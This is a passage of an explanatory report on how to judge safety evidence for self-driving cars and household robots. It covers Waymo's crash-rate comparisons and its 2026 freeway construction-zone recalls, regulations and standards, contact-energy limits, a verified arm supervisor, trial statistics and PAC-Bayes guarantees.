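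Chance therefore cannot explain the difference, but a systematic error in the human figures could explain part of it. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction would fall from 82 to 74 percent. The human rate also varies far more between cities than Waymo's, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's is between 0.52 and 0.86 in each of the five cities. Much of the gap between Waymo's 90 percent reduction in San Francisco and its 65 percent reduction in Los Angeles comes from the difference in human rates.

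Waymo's 183 injury crashes amount to one every 1.5 million miles, or about 17 per million hours at 25 miles per hour. That is close to the limit of 20 in the invented safety case, but the two figures measure different things. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, including many that its cars did nothing to cause. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records also omit vehicles that weren't touched. If a Waymo car braked for no reason and the driver behind swerved into a cyclist, the total would not include the cyclist's injury.

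Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions. Waymo's reduction was 48 percent for these and 96 percent for collisions between vehicles at intersections. The totals combine crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead with those in which another driver hit it from behind, so they are poor evidence of how well Waymo's cars keep their distance.

### What the record shows about deaths

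The mileage is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND, but that figure applies only to a fleet that has driven the whole distance without a death. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It reports three crashes with serious injury or death, and any or none of them may have been fatal.

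If none of the three was fatal, the fatal crash rate is at most 1.1 per 100 million miles at 95 percent confidence, about the same as the American death rate that RAND used. If all three were fatal, the upper limit is 2.9. The record is therefore consistent with a fatal crash rate either well below or above the human one. RAND's figure is also an imperfect comparison for city taxis, because it counts deaths instead of crashes and includes freeways and country roads.

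Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the company's driving software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Much of the first result comes from replacing a driver who made a fatal mistake with one that does not speed or drink. The simulations also leave out any crashes that only a machine would cause, because they reconstruct crashes that people caused.

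The three serious crashes are still some evidence about deaths. Most fatal crashes resemble serious ones in speed and type, so a fleet with 95 percent fewer serious crashes probably has fewer fatal ones too. But this inference is based on how human drivers crash. An automated car that drove into one rare kind of obstacle at full speed could have few serious crashes, with an unusually high share of them fatal.

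### Criticisms and replies

Waymo's staff did the analysis, and the company profits from a good result. Waymo replies that it published the method in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can repeat the calculation from public crash reports. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. The institute examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places and years.

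Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo's own figures up to June 2026 show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there. Both results could be right, because the institute's data end 18 months earlier and include minor crashes, which Waymo's cars may be worse at avoiding. Waymo's figure for Austin is also based on only about 11 injury crashes.

Some analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The comparison with people driving in the same districts partly answers this, but it provides no evidence about other roads, and none of the five cities has much snow. The match is incomplete even within a district, because crash rates are higher late at night and Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day using the public mileage estimates, which are annual averages.

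The average human driver may also be too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a rough estimate, if impaired and inattentive drivers caused half of the human injury crashes while covering few of the miles, attentive drivers would have had about 512 injury crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's 183 would still be 64 percent fewer.

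Waymo's cars are also newer than most, with better brakes and crash protection. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

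Another difficulty is that the 271 million miles combine many versions of the software. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for a comparison, and that recent versions account for most of them. This is a reasonable answer when judging past performance. For the next version, the company has to rely on its safety case, and it treats the road record as a check on that process after release. The record also reflects the whole service, including remote staff who advise a car when it meets something unusual. A company that bought the same cars without the staff could not expect the same crash rate.

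### The closed freeway lanes of 2026

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Waymo's account of the early cases, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six incidents in Phoenix in April. Cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and resumed using freeways on 25 June.

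The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo changed the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones three days later. The next day, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

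California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all its markets and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy. The company says nobody was hurt and none of the autumn incidents led to a collision.

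Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that entering a closed lane is harmless. Even if the entries were independent, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as 24 percent at 95 percent confidence. The entries were not fully independent, since three of the cars entered on the same day.

### Which assumption failed

A proof about freeway driving needs a description of the lanes a car may use. In these incidents, the description included closed lanes. The cars had left the conditions covered by parts 5 and 7 of the safety case without responding correctly.

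Waymo gave two causes for the May incidents, and they call for different repairs. Some cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, and a proof that assumed correct lane information would not have covered that perception error. The software may also have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car with that fault could recognise the cones correctly and still drive between them, because its requirements gave the closure a lower priority than those hazards.

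In an earlier recall, the fault was more clearly in the response to a correct observation, so better cameras would not have helped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down for it, but not stop.

Machine learning is probably only part of what makes automated vehicles difficult to assure. Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open world in which the vehicles drive, and would remain even if engineers wrote all the software by hand. The software would still need information about which lanes were closed, and the engineers might still rank two rules in the wrong order.

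### Whether a monitor could have caught it

A runtime monitor could have caught at least some of the entries, because cones and signs are visible before a car reaches them. Waymo's June update included something close to a monitor. When the software detected that the car might be in a construction zone, it slowed the car. Slowing down is useful even when the detection is uncertain, because it shortens the stopping distance. With the earlier example values for response time and braking, a car needs about 95 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second, and about 15 metres at 10 metres per second.

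An unusual arrangement of cones can defeat both the planner and the monitor if they share a perception network. A simple detector that responds only to rows of similar objects across or along a lane would give the monitor a separate source of information, but the car would sometimes stop on a freeway for cones that a road crew had left behind.

Records of planned roadworks would have helped in Phoenix, and Waymo's remedy included better identification of planned closures. Such records are less useful when a crew moves the cones during the night or closes a lane after an accident. One car's failure could also serve as a warning for the rest of the fleet. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May. Since all the cars ran similar software, the first failure was good evidence that more would follow, and a rule that kept every car away from that stretch of freeway after the first entry might have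 stopped some of the others.

The autumn incidents occurred after Waymo had improved recognition, changed the priorities and given remote staff more ability to help. These measures may have prevented many entries, but a regulator cannot tell how many from the number of incidents alone. Eight entries would be a very poor result among 100 closures and a much better one among 100,000, so the regulator also needs to know how many closures the cars correctly avoided.

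### What a distance bound would have said

The cars would probably have satisfied a bound on distance throughout these incidents. A car that passes between two cones and drives along an empty lane can keep a safe distance from every cone, worker and vehicle. The car that tried to overtake the police could also have kept its distance from them. A proof that the cars met such a bound could have been correct, but it would not have revealed the risk of these incidents.

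The bound would still have been useful, because it would have made a car stop for a lorry parked in the closed lane if the car detected the lorry from far enough away. But people in a construction zone expect no traffic, so someone may step out from behind that lorry when a car is 20 metres away. An environment assumption about how pedestrians behave near moving traffic does not describe them.

The missing requirement is that the car never enters a closed lane. This is easy to write in temporal logic once somebody has defined "closed", but the definition has to cover cones, signs, barriers and a police car weaving across the road. A speed limit near anything that resembles a construction zone is easier to state and check. It would not have kept the cars out, but it would have made entering less dangerous.

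California responded by removing freeways from Waymo's permitted operating domain. To return to them, the company has to show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. By the 3/n rule, cars running the new software would have to encounter 3,000 typical closures without entering any to show with 95 percent confidence that they enter at most 1 in 1,000.

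### What regulators and standards require

The main regulations and standards for automated vehicles call for evidence and mostly let the manufacturer choose its form. None of them requires a formal proof that a car stays within a bound.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems is not yet in force, because countries can object until the end of January 2027. Besides the tests mentioned earlier, it requires a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring of the vehicles in service. A proof could be part of the safety case, but the tests would still be necessary.

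Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo's comparison with the average driver does not directly show whether its vehicles meet that standard. Before releasing software, Waymo also compares it with a model of a sober driver who is already watching the hazard. This is closer to the British standard, but the result depends on how the driver is modelled. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, so repeated entries into closed lanes could count against a vehicle even if nobody was hurt.

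In the United States, federal oversight happens mostly after a vehicle is released. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, and an analysis for the California State Assembly counted 927 reports from automated-vehicle companies in 12 months. NHTSA can also seek a recall when it finds a safety defect. Waymo's recall documents describe faults, causes and remedies, but the company was not required to prove that a remedy works in every case.

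States decide where automated vehicles may drive. In California, the DMV issues the permits and the Public Utilities Commission oversees passenger service. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger operational design domain in August, three months before the DMV barred the cars from freeways. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes stricter criteria for showing that a vehicle is ready, and officially declared emergency zones that automated vehicles must leave or avoid. These zones give a car information that does not depend on its cameras, and a similar system for roadworks could have warned Waymo's cars about closed lanes.

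The technical standards go into more detail about the argument:

- **UL 4600** is the standard most closely concerned with safety cases for autonomous products. It lists subjects that the argument has to address and asks for evidence on each, without prescribing a particular method or an acceptable crash rate.
- **ISO 26262** deals with hazards from faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. It recommends formal verification for software units with the two highest safety ratings, but accepts other methods.
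- **ISO 21448** deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that works as designed and still fails to recognise a construction zone.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** covers the parts of a vehicle that use AI, including the choice of training data and the monitoring of performance after release.

ISO 26262 comes closest to requiring proof, but a verified software unit is a small part of a car. The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Nolte and colleagues note that what counts as unreasonable depends on society's values, and that the standard considers risk in terms of physical harm. A broader definition could include poor interactions with emergency services, such as the attempt to overtake the police, in which nobody was hurt.

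ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have written safety requirements for the whole vehicle. Nolte and colleagues criticise it for giving no specific method to connect these requirements with the performance of a neural network. A manufacturer may know that its network recognises 99.9 percent of the cones in a test set but not how often its cars will enter a closed lane. A perception contract is one way to make the connection.

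## Judging the evidence for a household robot

Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers over 271 million miles of driving on streets that share a traffic code. Robots that do general housework are only starting to reach private homes, so their makers have no comparable record. A safety case for such a robot must rely more on proofs about physical limits and on small trials.

### Why homes are harder to specify than roads

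Traffic law limits which movements a self-driving car must be designed to handle, and Pek and Althoff's supervisory system used it to predict every legal movement of nearby road users. No such rules apply in a home, where a toddler may crawl under a robot's arm or a dog may run between its legs. Engineers there can assume only physical limits, such as how fast a child can move.

Homes also differ far more than roads do. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a paper on a robot model meant to work in unfamiliar homes, notes that every home has different objects in different places. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, contrasts homes with factories, which a company can design around its robots and keep stable. Nobody wants to retrain a household robot after buying new pans or a different duvet. Housework also demands precision, since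 a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

The possible harms are more varied too. A household robot could crush a finger, spill boiling water, fall on a child or hand someone the wrong medicine, and no single quantity covers all of these. The simplest bound for a car is a minimum distance from people, but that bound would prevent a household robot from handing anyone a cup.

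One advantage of homes is that robots can work slowly in them. A wheeled robot moving at 0.5 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared stops within 12.5 centimetres, and it can then wait until people move away. Rivière and Denain note that a slow robot still saves its owner time, because the owner can do something else meanwhile. Needless stops are therefore much less of a problem than they are on a motorway.

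### Which requirements have a measurable bound

| Requirement | Quantity to bound | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The arm never hits a person too hard | Energy at contact | Knowing where people are |
| The robot stays out of the nursery | Position | Errors in the robot's estimate of its position |
| The robot does not break a glass | Grip force | Unknown strength and slipperiness of the glass |
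| The robot seldom falls near people | Falls per hour | Collecting enough hours of walking |
| The robot hands over the right medicine | Match between package and prescription | Loose tablets and mislabelled boxes |
| The robot never ruins anything valuable | None agreed | Defining "valuable" |

A forbidden zone is among the easiest requirements to write. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never be in the conference room while the room is busy, which takes one short formula in temporal logic. The robotics company 1X promises "no go" zones for its household robot NEO, according to The Robot Report. The robot has to stop before it reaches the boundary of such a zone. If it moves at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to respond, brakes as above and knows its position to within 10 centimetres, it must trigger the stop about 28 centimetres away. It needs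 a larger margin if its arms must also stay out.

A robot must grip a glass hard enough to hold it but not so hard that it breaks. To lift a glass of mass m between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least mg/(2μ), where g is gravitational acceleration and μ measures the friction between finger and glass. For a 0.3-kilogram glass with μ = 0.4, the minimum is 3.7 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.1, the minimum rises to 14.7 newtons. A thin glass that breaks at 12 newtons then has no safe grip, and the robot should leave it alone or support it from below. NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, cautions that the robot still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

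Engineers can sometimes replace a vague requirement with a narrower one. A robot could hand over only sealed packages with a barcode on a pharmacist's list, instead of recognising tablets by sight. Engineers would then prove that the robot compares two codes correctly, and the pharmacist would remain responsible for the list. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot called BERT 2 that assembles a table with a person. The robot should hand over a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure all meet set conditions.

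"Do not ruin anything valuable" is much harder to replace with a rule that can be checked. A child's drawing may look like waste paper, and people in the same household may disagree about whether to keep it. The owner could list objects that the robot must never touch, and the robot could ask before it throws anything away. These rules can be checked, but they protect only the objects the owner remembered to list.

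A robot's rules for choosing between tasks are easier to verify than its movements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the verification of such rules on Care-O-bot, a robot assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Groups of high-level rules determine what the robot does, and researchers verified properties of these decisions by model checking, in which software explores every state a model can reach. Owners can create new behaviours, so the researchers also provided support for verifying these. The verification covers which action the robot chooses, but not whether its arm carries it out safely.

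Research on learned components is less common. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers published from 2007 to 2024. Model checking appeared in 130 of them, but only 31 applied formal methods to a component such as a neural network.

### Contact energy

The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², where v is its speed and m is its effective mass, the mass a person would feel at the point of contact. The effective mass depends on the arm's posture and is usually less than the mass of the whole arm. If the effective mass is 4 kilograms, a sixfold increase in speed from 0.25 to 1.5 metres per second increases the energy 36-fold, from 0.125 to 4.5 joules.

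Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, compiled energy limits for contact with people. The limits for blunt contact come from the final draft of ISO 10218-2, a standard for industrial robots, and most of those for sharp shapes come from experiments on skin damage. The speeds in brackets are the fastest that an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms could move without exceeding each limit:

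| Body part | Blunt contact | Sharp edge, person free to move | Sharp edge, person clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J (0.49 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.43 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) |
| Chest | 1.6 J (0.89 m/s) | 0.2 J (0.32 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) |
| Face | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) |

The draft standard also allows a simpler method, which treats any contact as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 metres per second. At that speed, the 4-kilogram arm slightly exceeds the limit for the face, and with a sharp edge it reaches about six times the limit for a clamped person. Thumm and colleagues likewise conclude that the simple rule does not guarantee safety for heavy robots or sharp tools.

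The limits are uncertain. Results from studies of pain and injury vary widely, and Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves like the skin of dewclaws, the small upper claws on some animals' legs. Their list has no separate values for children or pets. Contact energy also doesn't account for other dangers, such as a pan at 200 degrees, which can burn someone at any speed.

### Why a speed limit does not cover a fall

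If a 30-kilogram robot falls over and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases mgh = 30 × 9.81 × 0.7, or about 206 joules, which is more than 1,600 times the energy of the arm at 0.25 metres per second. The mass is realistic, since NEO weighs just under 66 pounds (30 kilograms) and is 5 feet 5 inches tall, according to Notebookcheck's *1X NEO*.

A person under the robot would not necessarily absorb all 206 joules, because the floor and the robot's joints would take some. But to stay within the chest limit of 1.6 joules, the person would have to absorb less than 1 percent of that energy. A proof that the arm never moves faster than 0.25 metres per second can therefore be correct without addressing the largest mechanical danger.

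Soft padding reduces the force of an impact by spreading it over a greater distance. Absorbing 206 joules within 2 centimetres takes an average force of about 10,300 newtons, compared with about 4,100 within 5 centimetres. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) reports that NEO has a soft body and moves slowly. Designers can also use a wide, heavy wheeled base, which makes a fall much less likely but cannot climb stairs.

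Engineers need a separate bound on how often a two-legged robot falls near people. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot falls at most once in 10,000 hours of walking, they need 30,000 hours without a fall, by the 3/n rule. A thousand robots that each walk for two hours a day would reach that total in 15 days. However, the robots would have to walk in homes like the customers' homes, because falls on test floors are a poor guide to falls over a toy on a dark landing.

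### A verified supervisor for a robot arm

Thumm and colleagues built a supervisor called SARA shield that lets an arm move quickly near people while limiting the energy of any contact. It uses the same principle as the supervisors for cars, with a fallback that brakes the arm along its planned path until it stops. On the real arm, it repeated the following check about 167 times a second:

1. It takes the next short movement that the learned controller wants and adds a complete braking manoeuvre.
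2. It computes everywhere that each part of the arm and each part of a person's body could be during that time.
3. If the two could meet, it determines whether the arm could clamp the person against a surface or between two of its own parts.
4. It checks the arm's energy against the limit for that body part and type of contact. If the check succeeds, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise, it follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

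Treating every contact as clamping would be safe but slow. The software can rule out clamping against a table if the person cannot reach the table in time, if the gap between arm and table is wider than the body part, or if every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the table. It also accounts for people who have one hand on top of the other by adding the thicknesses of the two hands, because the arm could clamp both in a gap too wide to clamp one.

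To measure the cost in performance, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, within the arm's workspace. They then simulated how far the arm would have got under different supervisors, as a percentage of its progress without one:

| Supervisor | Progress with a blunt tool |
|---|---|
| Stops if anyone is within 1.17 metres of the arm's base | 6.8% |
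| Always limits speed to 0.25 metres per second | 38.5% |
| Stops at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

In a trial with a real arm and a sharp-edged tool, SARA shield reached 93.7 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for the supervisor that stops at the last moment. A less conservative proof can therefore make the robot more useful while keeping it safe, if the proof's assumptions hold.

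Thumm and colleagues also tested the energy limits physically. They made the arm strike a force sensor with tools of four shapes, using settings for five body parts, and repeated each combination five times. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. In another experiment, the arm hit pendulums of different masses, and the energy of the swing never exceeded the limit. The swing shows only the energy the arm passed on, which can be less than the energy it carried. At higher speeds, the readings were well below the limit, which the researchers think may mean the collisions were not perfectly elastic.

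These tests support the model of the arm, but several assumptions would be difficult to meet in a home:

- **Position.** The supervisor has to know where people are, with a bounded error and delay. The laboratory used a motion-tracking system. A household robot would have to rely on its own sensors, which a sofa or its own arm can block.
- **Speed.** No part of a person's body may approach faster than 1.6 metres per second. A running child can exceed this.
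- **Behaviour.** People may not move into a harmful contact themselves. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, moving at 1.6 metres per second, carries 0.77 joules. This is above the hand limit even if the arm is standing still.
- **Furniture.** The supervisor needs a description of every surface that could clamp someone. An owner may move a chair at any time.

The proof also covers only the first impact. The researchers added a separate mechanism that responds within 100 milliseconds to limit the squeezing force when the arm clamps someone. The whole argument assumes that a stopped arm is safe, which is reasonable for an arm on a fixed base but false for a robot that has to keep its balance.

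### What successful trials show about a learned policy

Many new household robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towels" and produces movements. A supervisor can limit the speed and energy of those movements, but the probability that the robot will fold the towels in a new home has to be estimated statistically.

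By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, 20 successes in 20 trials support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is at least 86 percent. Supporting a claim of at least 99 percent would take 299 successes in a row.

The trials must also vary in the same way as later use. A policy might always work in 90 percent of homes and always fail in the other 10 percent, perhaps because of dark worktops. If all 100 trials took place in one randomly chosen home, there would be a 90 percent chance that every trial succeeded. One trial in each of 100 randomly chosen homes would almost always reveal the problem, since the chance of 100 successes is about 1 in 38,000.

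According to Rivière and Denain, a robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4 percent. This is good evidence that the robot can fold napkins reliably in that setting, but the test conditions were narrow. Physical Intelligence's model learned from about 104 homes and could tidy unfamiliar ones, but it often failed on the first attempt.

In September 2026, Figure published a much broader test of its Helix 2.5 model. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and completed 56 percent of the trials. A model without the same training on human behaviour completed 9 percent. *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials and describes the evaluation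 as blind.

The scoring was strict. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a living room counted as tidy only if all 13 to 15 toys were in the basket, and a trial failed if a person intervened even once for safety. Figure had trained the robots on the three tasks elsewhere, so the test measured how well they applied those skills to new homes and objects.

If the 420 trials were independent, the 56 percent would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But there were about 14 trials per home, and a narrow bedroom could hinder every attempt to make the bed there. In the extreme case where all trials in a home had the same result, the margin would be about 18 points. The 30 homes, which Figure rented, were also all in the San Francisco Bay Area, so they may not represent homes elsewhere.

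A success rate doesn't measure safety, because it counts all failures equally. Some of the 183 failures may have been badly folded towels, and others may have been movements that a person had to stop. Rivière and Denain suggest that 90 percent reliability at laundry and cleaning would open a large consumer market. At that rate, a robot that did ten chores a day would fail about once a day, which is tolerable when it is folding towels but not when it is handling pans of boiling water.

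Checking a safety target takes far more data. If a robot does ten chores a day and its maker wants at most one injury per 1,000 robot-years, the limit is one injury in 3.65 million chores. Supporting a claim that the robot meets this limit takes about 11 million chores without an injury. Ten thousand robots could do that many in 110 days, but they would already be in people's homes.

### Guarantees for homes the robot has not seen

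Engineers usually set aside some homes for testing, because a policy may have memorised the homes it trained in. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") lets them use the same homes for training and for the guarantee. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied the theory to robots.

Before looking at the training environments, the engineers choose a probability distribution P₀ over possible policies. Training changes it to a new distribution P that favours the policies that did well. In use, the robot draws a policy at random from P. If N training environments are independent samples from the same source as future ones, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

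failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in training + √( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

Both failure rates are averages over the policies in P. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training moved P from P₀ and is zero if they are the same. Memorising the training environments usually requires moving P far from P₀, which increases the penalty.

Suppose the failure rate in training is 8 percent, with N = 1,000, KL = 2 and δ = 0.01. The square root is then about 0.073, so the failure rate in new environments is at most 15.3 percent. A tighter version of the formula gives 12.6 percent.

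Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that had to drive among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. They compared the guaranteed success rate with an estimate of the true rate from 100,000 new environments:

| Training environments | Guaranteed success | Estimated true success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

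The guarantee is 9 percentage points too cautious with 100 environments and about 1 point with 10,000. Testing the finished policy in 1,000 fresh environments would give a similar guarantee of about 89 percent, but would require twice as many environments in total.

A simulated arm that learned to grasp 2,000 objects had a guaranteed success rate of at least 70.6 percent, and it succeeded with 82.0 percent of 1,000 new objects. A small real drone had a guaranteed rate of at least 88.6 percent and avoided obstacles in 18 of 20 flights. By themselves, those flights show only that the success rate is at least about 72 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so they are consistent with the guarantee but a weak test of it. The drone also had no obstacle sensor of its own and used simulated readings supplied by a motion-tracking system.

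The method is harder to apply to a large household model. The wheeled robot's policies in the table were mixtures of 50 simple steering rules, which kept KL below 4. When Majumdar and colleagues allowed a continuous range of rules with ten adjustable numbers, the guarantee from 100 environments fell to 77.6 percent, although the true success rate rose to 92.5 percent. A model with billions of weights could have a far larger KL. With 100 homes and a KL of 200, the square root in the formula exceeds 1, so the formula provides no guarantee.

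A better starting distribution, P₀, reduces KL. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) proposes using generative models to help choose P₀, so that training on the real environments changes the distribution less. P₀ must still be chosen independently of the real environments used in the formula.

The guarantee also depends on where the training environments came from, as *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) emphasises in its review of the method. Majumdar and colleagues offer a version for future environments that differ from the training ones by at most a stated amount. In their example, obstacles became larger on average, and the guarantee from 5,000 environments was 80.3 percent, while the true rate was about 91.8 percent. They could calculate how much the environments differed because they had generated both sets of obstacles. For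 homes in another country, someone would have to estimate this from data.

Even a valid guarantee is an average over homes, so a robot with a guaranteed success rate of 90 percent might fail every time in one home in ten. A trial period in each home, with the robot moving slowly and handling nothing dangerous, would help identify such homes.

### Household robots on sale in late 2026

Robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers are common, but they do one job each. NEO, which 1X offers for $20,000 or a $499 monthly subscription, is one of the first general-purpose robots on sale to households. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that the company has started full production in California and plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year.

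For now, NEO depends heavily on human operators. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reported in October that an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot. 1X has said that NEO will do simple things such as opening doors by itself, and that owners can schedule a remote operator for chores it does not know.

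Hours of operation under remote control can help to test a supervisor that limits contact energy, because the supervisor works in the same way whether a network or a person chooses the movements. But those hours provide little support for claims about the network's own decisions. A maker that reports a million hours without an injury should therefore state how many were autonomous.

Public evidence about incidents is also limited. In November 2025 Figure's former head of product safety sued the company, alleging that it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Even if such incidents were undisputed, nobody could calculate an injury rate from them without knowing how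 many hours the robots had worked near people.

### Standards for household robots

The main international safety standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. It requires the maker to identify hazards, assess the risks and reduce them, first through design and then through protective functions and warnings. It mainly covers harm to people but can also cover harm to pets and property. It does not require a mathematical proof or set an acceptable number of injuries per hour.

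The contact limits in ISO 10218-2 are more precise, but the standard is for industry, where an employer can train staff, mark off part of the floor and keep children out. A maker of household robots can use the same limits but has to justify applying them to a toddler or an elderly person with fragile skin.

Industrial standards also generally treat a stopped robot as safe, but a two-legged robot can fall when it stops. In 2025 an international working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for robots that need active control to stay upright. This standard is also for industrial robots, so makers of household robots will still have to show what happens when a robot loses its balance beside a child.
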